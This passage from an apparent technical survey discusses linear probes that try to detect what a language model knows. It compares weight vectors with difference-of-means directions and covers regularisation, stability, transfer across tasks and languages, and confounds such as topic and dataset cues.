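| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
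|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight vector and activation pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair of five trained versions: weight vector | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar pair of five trained versions: pattern or difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first two rows look much like the two-coordinate example, with the weight vector roughly 73 to 77 degrees from the pattern. The two are still far more aligned than random directions, which in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. But with a cosine of 0.30, only 9% of the weight vector's squared length lies along the pattern.

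The last two rows measure stability. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each task's questions into five parts and trained five versions of the probe, leaving out a different part each time. Any two versions therefore share three quarters of their training questions, so two probes trained with no questions in common would probably agree less than these figures suggest.

These probes were trained on states from the middle of written reasoning, many of the tasks involved arithmetic or logic, and the labels recorded what happened when a state was copied into another run, so none of them were known/unknown probes. The two vectors could be closer together or further apart for a probe that reads the last token of a trivia question. Anyone who has trained such a probe can check this with the stored hidden states, without running the language model again.

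### Why one dataset can support many weight vectors

If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, the data cannot determine w. Some vector v must then be perpendicular to every training state, which means that v·h = 0 for all of them. For any such v,

(w + v)·h = w·h

so w and w + v give every training example the same score. With Aijaz and colleagues' 4,000 training facts and 4,096 entries per state, there are at least 96 independent directions in which w could change without affecting a single training score.

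Even more vectors separate the training labels, because they do not have to give identical scores. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts tested. The probes were trained without a penalty on the length of their weight vectors, so the paper uses only the vectors' direction. With standard training methods, that direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The widest-gap direction is unique, but it depends on the few examples closest to the boundary.

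An L2 penalty also gives a unique answer. Adding a vector such as v would lengthen w without improving any training score, so the penalty removes it. But the penalty favors w for being short, which isn't evidence about how the model represents knowledge. If two coordinates are exact copies of the signal, h1 = h2 = s, then the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) all recover s perfectly. Of these, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest L2 penalty, while the L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, is the same for the first three. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) makes the same point about brain data. A fitting procedure may select one of two equally informative measurements and ignore the other, so a weight near zero doesn't show that a coordinate lacks information.

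The strength of the penalty can rotate w as well as shorten it. For ridge regression, the formula becomes

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty thus has the same effect on the direction of w as adding independent noise of variance λ to every coordinate. In the two-coordinate example with a noise variance of 0.01, it gives:

| Penalty λ | Direction of w | Cosine with difference of means | AUROC |
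|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.01, −3) | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2.01, −3) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 10 | (11.01, −3) | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 100 | (101.01, −3) | 1.00 | 0.68 |

As the penalty grows, w turns towards the difference of means and cancels less of the noise. Two papers that used different penalties could therefore report quite different "knowledge directions" from the same hidden states. This table assumes we know the means and covariances exactly. With few examples, a penalty can also improve accuracy.

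A strong penalty also affects the activation pattern. At λ = 10 the pattern is no longer exactly (1, 0), and its cosine with the difference of means is 0.96. Haufe and colleagues derive the limiting case, in which the pattern becomes the difference of means multiplied by the covariance matrix. Multiplying by the covariance matrix pulls the pattern towards the directions in which the states vary most. For two labelled groups, the difference of means is simpler to report because it doesn't require choosing a penalty.

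Rescaling a coordinate has opposite effects on its weight and its entry in the difference of means. Standardising the two-coordinate example, without the added noise, divides h1 by about 3.16 and leaves h2 unchanged. The weight vector becomes (3.16, −3) and the difference of means becomes (0.63, 0), so the cosine between them rises from 0.32 to 0.73. The first principal component moves from (0.96, 0.29) to (0.71, 0.71). A cosine therefore means little unless the paper states whether it was measured before or after standardising.

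### Accurate probes with unstable directions

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a second sample would give the same direction. They studied sentiment, using 100 pairs of messages per language in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message on the same topic. They used ten of the 25 topics to choose a layer, then randomly split the other fifteen into two groups and computed the difference of means in each. They repeated the split 100 times and averaged the cosine between the two directions.

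At the last token, the average cosine between the directions from two samples, across four models, was between 0.74 and 0.87 for English, between 0.59 and 0.76 for Hausa, and between 0.10 and 0.40 for Yoruba. Yet probes predicted sentiment better than chance in every language. For the smallest Gemma model on Yoruba, the cosine was 0.10 and the probe's accuracy was 62.5%. A probe can therefore beat chance even when two samples give nearly perpendicular directions, though this accuracy is too modest to show that the same can happen with an excellent probe.

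Said and colleagues then compared the difference of means with the weight vectors of logistic regression probes trained on the same halves. In all 23 comparisons, the weight vectors from the two halves agreed less than the differences of means did, and the gap was statistically clear in 17. Each half contained only about 30 pairs, far fewer than the number of dimensions. Mehrafarin and Konstas had many more states per probe and still found weight vectors less stable than differences of means. This is probably because the general formula divides by the variance along each axis, so a small error in estimating a very small variance can produce a large error in w.

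A stable direction can still represent the wrong property. In one model, Said and colleagues found a layer where the Yoruba sentiment directions from different halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.94 on the topics used to choose the layer. But the sentiment direction was almost identical to the one that separated long messages from short ones, with an absolute cosine of 0.997. They excluded layers where this absolute cosine was 0.15 or more.

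Confounds are harder to control with known and unknown questions because each question has only one label for a given model, so the dataset has no natural pairs. In paired data, subtraction cancels whatever the two members share, such as the topic. Without pairs, the difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups of questions. Researchers can match the groups on length, popularity and type of question, but they can only match on properties they have thought to measure.

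### What a cosine between two weight vectors can show

Researchers often compare two probes, such as probes trained on different languages or datasets, by taking the cosine between their weight vectors. Two probes can detect the same thing even if this cosine is low. For example, if a state's two components, h1 and h2, are always equal, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give every state the same score, although their cosine is 0.

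A high cosine does not guarantee similar results either. In the original two-coordinate example, replacing w = (1, −3) with (1, −2) changes the score from s to s + n and lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.92, even though the cosine between the two vectors is 0.99. The AUROC falls because the small change in angle is in a direction where the states vary a great deal.

A more informative comparison is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same held-out items:

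correlation = (w·Cov(h)v) / √((w·Cov(h)w) × (v·Cov(h)v))

where w and v are now the weight vectors of the two probes. This takes account of how hidden states vary, and rescaling the coordinates does not change it. For the copied signal it gives 1, and for (1, −3) and (1, −2) it gives 0.71. Two probes can also give correlated scores because both track question difficulty, so a high correlation doesn't prove that either one detects knowledge.

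Sampling error lowers cosines too. If two directions each come from a noisy sample, their cosine will usually be below 1 even when the underlying directions are identical. Said and colleagues estimate how far below from r, the average cosine between two halves of the same dataset. For a full dataset, they replace r with

g = 2r / (1 + r)

and the expected cosine between datasets A and B, if both have the same underlying direction, is √(g_A × g_B). If r is 0.25 in both datasets, g is 0.4, and so is the expected cosine. An observed cosine of 0.4 would then be no evidence that the directions differ. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two samples are independent, which may not hold if they share topics, and Said and colleagues treat the result as a reference point and not as an upper limit.

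Cosines can also mislead when comparing different models, or a model and its fine-tuned version, because the coordinates may have changed. Leask and Al Moubayed address this by rewriting a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's hidden states, with no loss of performance on the task. Because this description refers to examples, it still applies after the whole space has been rotated, stretched or shifted. They found that, in some cases, a probe transferred badly from a base model to its fine-tuned version partly because of such changes.

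### A good detector need not be a good description

None of this may matter to someone who only wants to detect unknown questions. The large weight on h2 in the two-coordinate example improves detection, since removing it would lower the AUROC from 1 to 0.68. Pahde and colleagues agree that classifier weights may be the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that a surgeon needs to know where a signal comes from, whereas a brain-computer interface that a patient uses to communicate only has to decode the signal accurately.

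The reply is right for detection on data like the training data, but the cancellation may stop working if the data changes. Suppose that in new questions h1 is s + n instead of s + 3n, while h2 is still n. The old weight vector (1, −3) then gives a score of s − 2n, with an AUROC of 0.76. The difference of means, which doesn't rely on cancellation, reaches 0.92. A known/unknown probe could face the same problem when a developer moves it from trivia questions to a conversation, where other properties may vary together in new ways. The example shows only that this can happen, so a developer would have to compare both vectors on the new data to see whether it does.

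The reply also doesn't support the claim about the knowledge boundary, because that claim is about how the model's states differ between unknown and known items. The difference between the two groups' mean states describes that change more directly, though it also includes anything else that differs between the groups.

One way to separate these influences is to reverse the probe. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), Shen, Bentum and colleagues predict hidden states from properties of the input, then remove one property at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. In their example, an ordinary probe of the speech model wav2vec2 identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but these figures don't show which property influences the hidden states more.

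To study knowledge, a researcher could predict each hidden state from the known/unknown label together with the question's topic, length and popularity. The label's coefficients would then give the direction in which known and unknown items differ when the other properties are held constant. These coefficients would still be correlations, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Testing whether the language model uses this direction would require experiments that change the hidden states.

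### A checklist for reporting a direction

A paper that presents a knowledge direction should give readers enough information to tell which vector it is and how far to trust it:

1. Name the vector (weights, difference of means, activation pattern or principal component), along with the layer and token position.
2. State whether its coordinates are raw or standardised. If it is a weight vector, give the penalty, the number of training examples and the number of dimensions.
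3. Report the held-out AUROC of both the weight vector and the difference of means, and the cosine between them.
4. Measure stability by training on two halves of the data that share no questions or subjects, using items that played no part in choosing the layer.
5. Report how closely the direction matches those for question length, popularity and topic.
6. When comparing two directions, give the correlation between their scores on the same items, and the cosine that sampling error alone would produce.

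## Is there one knowledge direction or several?

If a weight vector marks a general boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't, a probe trained on one kind of question should also work on others. Probes often transfer between different kinds of factual recall questions, but they often fail when the new questions need several steps of reasoning. The evidence mostly suggests that there are several directions, some of which many tasks share. However, a probe can fail on new data even when the direction is the same, so a failed transfer doesn't by itself prove that there are several.

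### From trivia to other questions

For each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Three ask for facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won an Olympic event. The fourth contains single calculations, and the fifth, GSM8K, contains word problems that take several steps. These are the AUROCs:

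| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Calculations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
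| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |

Five of the six probes did better on cities than on the trivia questions they were trained on. A text classifier trained on the same trivia reached only 0.66 to 0.71 on cities, so the probes had learned more than which wordings go with right answers.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions. But the trivia probes scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on single calculations, which doesn't fit this well. That dataset may be easy to rank, though, because it mixes sums like 5 plus 2 with products like 531 times 955. GSM8K is harder, since the models had to answer without writing out any steps and were right only 11% to 44% of the time. At the end of the question, a model may not yet have done the computation that determines whether its answer will be right.

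The model's activations still carry some information about correctness on GSM8K, since probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65–67% of its questions correctly, while the trivia probes managed 50%. These accuracies appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, so 50% is guessing. Results also depend on the layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer on trivia was layer 76 of 80. Layer 32, which was chosen on the test data, gave a higher AUROC than layer 76 on both GSM8K (0.625 versus 0.499) and calculations (0.979 versus 0.835).

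Probes trained on the narrower datasets transferred less reliably. The cities and birth-year probes sometimes worked on other datasets, but the weight vectors from most of the narrow datasets were nearly perpendicular to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think some of these probes learned cues that accompany correct answers in only one dataset, and that TriviaQA's variety makes this less likely.

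Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that got this reply lay further towards the "wrong" end of the trivia direction than questions the model answered wrongly. Both groups had the same label in training, so this is some evidence that the score tracks confidence as well as correctness. Individual cases are consistent with this, but they can't distinguish confidence from popularity. Among Mistral 7B's correct birth years, the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, who are also very famous. One of its highest-scoring errors was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year it missed by ten years.

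### From one language to another

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a probe trained in one language works in others. They trained a separate probe for each language and layer on questions with true and false premises, then applied each probe to the other languages. These probes detect false premises, not gaps in knowledge found by testing the model.

Transfer between languages was worst at layer 3 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. There, the probe trained on Chinese was right on 91% of Chinese questions but only 25–28% of questions in the other six languages. Transfer was best at layer 19, where accuracy was between 72% and 89% for every pair of languages.

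Even at layer 19, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. Most of this fall is not due to transfer, because a probe trained on Khmer reached only 81% on Khmer, 2 points above the English probe. The Khmer probe scored 80% on English, 9 points below the English probe. Xiao and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages such as Khmer transfer well to high-resource ones but not the reverse. Their conclusion holds if we compare each probe's accuracy on the other language with its accuracy on its own, but English transfers better to Khmer than Khmer does to English if we compare each probe with the one trained on the test language.

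They then tried two ways of making the hidden states of one language resemble those of another. Neither retrains the probe or uses its labels. The first is mean-shifting. If μ_en and μ_km are the average states for the English and Khmer versions of the training questions, a new Khmer state h becomes

h′ = h + (μ_en − μ_km)

The English probe then gives it the score

w·h′ + b = w·h + [b + w·(μ_en − μ_km)]

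The part in square brackets is the same for every Khmer question, so mean-shifting a whole language has the same effect as moving the threshold and can't change the AUROC. It still improved accuracy a great deal, so a misplaced threshold caused a large part of the gap between languages. The layer 3 results suggest the same, since many are close to 25% or 75%, as they would be if the probes put nearly every question in one class and the classes were in a ratio of three to one.

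The second method is linear projection. It looks for the matrix W that best turns each Khmer state into the state of the same question in English:

W = argmin ‖X_en − X_km W‖²

Each row of X_en and X_km holds the state for one question, in the same order. There were usually fewer questions than coordinates, so many matrices fit equally well, and the researchers took the smallest. In effect, this writes a new Khmer state as a weighted sum of the Khmer training states, as nearly as possible, and then takes the same weighted sum of their English counterparts. The English probe's score becomes

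(hW)·w + b = h·(Ww) + b

so projection gives Khmer a new weight vector, Ww. It can correct a rotation or a stretch as well as a shift.

Averaged over all languages, linear projection nearly closed the gap with the local probes, while mean-shifting left part of it, which is evidence that the direction itself differs somewhat between languages. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer (88.2%) came from applying a Malay probe to projected Khmer states. Xiao and colleagues suspect that projection removes noise specific to a language. Because these experiments vary the language but not the question, they can't show whether a probe for one kind of knowledge works for another.

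### Why a probe fails on new data

Mean-shifting and projection correct different faults, and a few measurements can show which fault a probe has. Suppose a trivia probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and that known trivia questions have the state (1, 0) and unknown ones (−1, 0). Here is how it would do on four new datasets, each half known and half unknown:

| New dataset | Known state | Unknown state | Old probe's AUROC | Old probe's accuracy | Refitted probe's AUROC |
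|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Different direction | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Reversed direction | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| No information | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

Accuracy is the same in three of the four cases. If the old probe's AUROC is still high, only the threshold has moved. If it has fallen, we need to train a new probe on the new data to find out whether the information is still there.

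Ministral 8B's trivia probe is a clear case of a shifted threshold. On the cities dataset, its AUROC was 0.840 but its accuracy was 50%, whereas a probe trained on cities reached 77% accuracy. A few labelled questions about cities would have been enough to find a better threshold.

A truth direction fitted to affirmative statements can reverse on negated ones, scoring false statements above true ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a direction fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds the same reversal in layers 4 to 10 of a model, although probes from those layers were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. The reversal disappeared in the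 middle layers. A layer where probes do very well on the training task can therefore be a poor choice for transfer.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which probes had to be refitted to work on a new dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were tested on HaluEval, whose items include a passage. Their AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but the weight vectors learned from TruthfulQA pointed in the wrong direction for HaluEval.

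Refitting can't show why the old probes pointed the wrong way. An old probe may have relied on a cue specific to its training data, in which case it never found the direction of interest. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for this with a "transfer floor". It trains a classifier on only the words of the original dataset, applies that classifier unchanged to the new dataset, and compares its result with the probe's.

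The paper applies the test to probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for telling true statements from false ones. One set of probes was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. The word-based classifier scored 0%, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes the first kind of statement true makes the second kind false. The probe on Llama-2-13B scored 7%, so it had probably learned much the same cue. The probe on the 70B model scored 55%. When the training set included both kinds of comparison and the test set contained Spanish–English translations, both probes scored 97%. Wording can't explain that result, because the word-based classifier scored 49%.

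A probe can perform worse on a new dataset even when it looks similar to the old one. Mishra and colleagues found that switching from one medical exam collection to another hurt performance more than changing the writing style or medical specialty.

### Evidence for a shared direction

The best evidence for a shared direction comes from training on many datasets and testing on a task that none of them covers. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was right 82% of the time on TruthfulQA and 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belonged to three other tasks. For LLaMA2-7B-chat, these probes were right about 70% of the time, compared with 65% when the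 researchers asked the model to judge the answers itself. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

These probes used the outputs of attention heads, not the residual stream, and classified answers that the researchers supplied. GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers in both the training and test datasets. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy by detecting GPT-4's style, and this would look like transfer.

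Cho and colleagues found a larger improvement with fewer datasets. In the five instruction-tuned models they tested, their probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. The same method hardly helped the older GPT-2 models, but these were smaller and not instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these differences was responsible.

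### Evidence for several directions

According to a summary by Mishra and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes trained to detect errors transfer within a family of tasks but fail across families. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern on 16 datasets, from trivia to programming. Their probes predict whether the model's next answer will be correct, as in the trivia experiments. Most did little better than guessing on datasets they weren't trained on, and most pairs of weight vectors were close to perpendicular. The exceptions were among similar tasks. Probes for three sets of mathematical word problems worked on one another's datasets, and so did many of the probes for factual questions.

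Many of these probes were not very accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a probe's own dataset ranged from 58% to 76%, even with the best layer for each, so there was little accuracy to transfer to other datasets. The near-perpendicular vectors are also weak evidence for several directions, since noise and uneven variance can both lower the cosine between two vectors. The same caution applies to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), which also finds nearly perpendicular correctness directions for different tasks.

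Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used seven datasets and read the hidden state at the end of the model's own answer. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA also worked on the other two, while probes trained on biology or mathematics did not work on other datasets. Training a probe on six datasets and testing it on the seventh still caused a large drop in performance. They then looked for the best weighted sum of the six probes' weight vectors, using labels from the seventh dataset to choose the coefficients. This also did worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset, so the direction needed for that dataset was not a combination of the other six.

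This conflicts with the improvements that Liu's and Cho's groups found on new tasks. At least two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Azizian's group trained on 6 datasets, while Liu's trained on 41, and Azizian's group judged answers that the model had generated rather than answers supplied by the researchers.

### How both can be true

A single probe that works on every task in its training set may be a sum of several task-specific probes, so its success doesn't establish that the tasks share a direction. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it was only slightly worse than seven separate probes, but adding the separate probes' weight vectors together worked about as well. If known and unknown items differ only in the first coordinate for task A and only in the second for task B, the vector (1, 1) classifies both tasks perfectly,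 although they have no direction in common.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specific directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but failed on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the data together also worked on these answers.

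To separate the directions, they used a procedure with two stages:

1. Train a probe on every type of data, remove its direction from all the hidden states, and train another on what is left. Repeating this gives several perpendicular directions that work across types. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the type.
2. Remove these shared directions, then train a new probe on each type separately. The new probes were accurate on their own type and close to guessing on the rest.

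The second stage is good evidence that specific directions exist, because the probes had nothing general left to use. The first stage is weaker evidence for general directions, since each direction it finds could be a sum of specific ones, as Ying and colleagues point out. The transfer between the five types of statement doesn't have this problem, because each of those probes was trained on only one type. But a language model generated four of the five sets of statements, so they could share cues unrelated to truth.

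Their work also helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about cosines. Across pairs of datasets, the ordinary cosine between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the hidden states accounted for 98%. This weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data used to compute the covariance. It can help explain why a probe failed on a new task, but developers can't use it to predict the failure, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that task.

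The directions can also change during training. In the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, probes for factual and other statements detected answers that the model had changed to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC fell to 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

Cho and colleagues reduced hidden states to a few dimensions chosen for their covariance with the correctness label, and their probes did best with between two and eight. The number of dimensions that works best within one dataset doesn't settle how many knowledge directions there are. For a two-way label, the first of these dimensions is just the difference of means. The others can help by cancelling unrelated variation, as the second coordinate did in the two-coordinate example, without representing correctness themselves. In November 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* still described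 whether there is a single direction or a richer structure as under active study.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Some of the disagreement arises because papers use similar words for different labels. Take a model that knows a lot about George Washington but gives the wrong city when asked where he was born:

| What the probe predicts | What the model receives | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
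| Whether the model knows the entity | "George Washington" | known |
| Whether its answer will be correct | "In what city was George Washington born?" | incorrect |
| Whether a statement is true | "George Washington was the first US president" | true |
| Whether a passage contains the answer | the birthplace question, with a passage about his presidency | no answer |

A perfect probe for one of these properties would misclassify some items if we used it for another. In ordinary datasets the labels still tend to agree, because a model usually answers more questions correctly about entities it knows well. A probe trained on one property can therefore work on data labeled for another, even if the model represents the two separately.

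Researchers have mostly studied the four properties one at a time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that Ferrando's group searched separately for features that respond to known entities and for features that predict correct answers. The fourth property is more about reading than recall.

To tell the properties apart, researchers would need items on which the labels disagree. For example, they could take people about whom a model knows some facts but not others, and apply an entity probe to the last token of each question. If the probe separated each person's known facts from the unknown ones no better than chance, while a probe refitted at that token separated them well, the entity direction would not be the one that predicts correct answers. The comparison should use AUROC computed separately for each person, so that a shifted threshold or the person's fame could not affect the result.

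## Does the probe detect knowledge or something correlated with it?

A probe can separate known questions from unknown ones without detecting knowledge if something else differs between the two groups. It might have memorised its training examples. It might also detect topics on which the model does well, questions that are easy for every language model, or the model's confidence, which a developer can already read from the output probabilities. A probe that does detect recall may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have tested all of these explanations, and most account for part of the signal.

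### Memorised labels

The control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 measures how well a probe can learn random labels. They define the selectivity of a probe as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For parts of speech, the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points, and the probe with one hidden layer had only 4.5. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe on both the part-of-speech task and the control task.

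Random labels are a weaker test for knowledge probes than for Hewitt and Liang's probes. In Hewitt and Liang's task, many of the same words appeared in the training and test sentences and kept their random labels, so a probe could improve its test accuracy by memorising them. A trivia question usually appears only once in a dataset. A probe that memorises random labels for its training questions has nothing to apply to the test questions, so its AUROC will be about 0.5 whatever the real probe has learned. Aijaz and colleagues got this result with shuffled labels, which rules out errors such as test questions leaking into the training set, but little else.

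The test becomes more demanding if the random labels depend on a feature that recurs across examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes on states from written reasoning, where a state's chance of producing a correct answer depended on its position in the reasoning. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting position. In one control, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful cue. The real probes scored higher than these control probes in all 50 cases, with an average lead in AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA and 0.263 on Qwen. Position alone gave an AUROC of only about 0.56 and 0.54, respectively. A knowledge study could similarly shuffle its labels within each question template.

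*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the original design because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. The word "love", for example, gets one fixed label in the control task but can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gives a longer description, even if it ends up accurate.

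High selectivity is not enough to show that hidden states encode knowledge, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it as a sign that they encode the probed property. In Tamoyan and colleagues' data, for example, Gemma 2 2B knew a much larger share of the facts about films than about players. A probe that only distinguished films from players would predict the real labels fairly well but not random labels, so its selectivity would be high.

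### Dataset and topic cues

The same problem arises when researchers pool questions from several sources. Suppose two datasets are the same size, and the model knows 90% of the questions in one and 10% in the other. A probe that only detects which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the pooled data and 0.5 within each dataset.

A linear classifier can identify which dataset a prompt came from using a model's hidden states. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of malicious-prompt detection, one did so with 86% accuracy at one layer and 89% at another. Trivia datasets may be harder to tell apart, but they also differ in style and subject matter. The simplest precaution is to calculate the AUROC separately for each dataset.

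Topics can play the same role within a dataset. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) describe several such shortcuts in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, and it can guess the answer when a question offers two options. Some answer lists are also incomplete. If a dataset gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have this fault.

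Seo and colleagues estimated how well a question's text alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer it correctly. They trained a classifier on embeddings from sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. sBERT has no access to LLaMA and is too small to hold many facts. The classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.826 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and between 0.667 and 0.701 on five other datasets.

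They then compared it with a classifier on LLaMA's hidden states. This was a three-layer network, so it was not a linear probe. They also divided the data so that no topic appeared in both the training and the test set:

| Dataset | LLaMA's hidden states | Question text alone |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics | 0.888 | 0.826 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 |
| Explain (long answers), same topics | 0.847 | 0.694 |
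| Explain (long answers), new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 |

On ParaRel, much of the probe's original score of 0.888 depended on topic. But the advantage of using hidden states over using the text grew from 0.06 to 0.13 on new topics, so the hidden states contain something that topic doesn't explain. On Explain, that advantage shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the part that comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is only an approximation, because it assumes that the two contributions add up. The lead also depends on the text encoder. A small encoder may not distinguish a famous name from an obscure one, and then any information about fame in the hidden states adds to the lead. However, Aijaz and colleagues found that popularity alone was a weak predictor, as was question length. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a stronger encoder, which beat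 the hidden-state probe on trivia for most models.

### Questions that are easy for every model

Another language model of similar size is a harder baseline than a text encoder, because it has learned many of the same facts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to predict whether a target model, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, would answer a question correctly. A self-probe reads the target's hidden states, while an external probe reads another model's hidden states on the same question. Both probes learn the same labels, so a probe on Llama's hidden states can predict whether Qwen will answer correctly.

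The main experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with a separate embedding model as a further baseline. Three of the five datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes were logistic regressions on the last token of the question, at every fifth layer.

On the full test sets, self-probes had little or no advantage. Perhaps models have no special information about their own success, and the probes detect how hard a question is. But Ashuach and colleagues point out that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. That much agreement could hide a real advantage.

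Suppose Qwen and Llama each answer half of the questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. Knowing exactly which questions Llama got right would then predict which ones Qwen got right with an AUROC of 0.80, without any information from Qwen. An external probe can therefore do well by detecting what Llama knows.

To remove this help, the researchers trained the probes on all the questions, then tested them, without retraining, on those where the two models disagreed. In that subset, Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, so Llama's record of successes would predict Qwen's with an AUROC of 0. A probe retrained there would learn to reverse that record and reach an AUROC of 1, still without any information from Qwen.

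These are the differences in AUROC between the self-probe and the best external probe, averaged over layers, from a version of the experiment that added Qwen-3-32B as another external model:

| Target model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.011 |
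| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.004 |

The paper's headline advantage of about 5% on facts is not a gain of five AUROC points. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

share closed = (self − external) / (1 − external)

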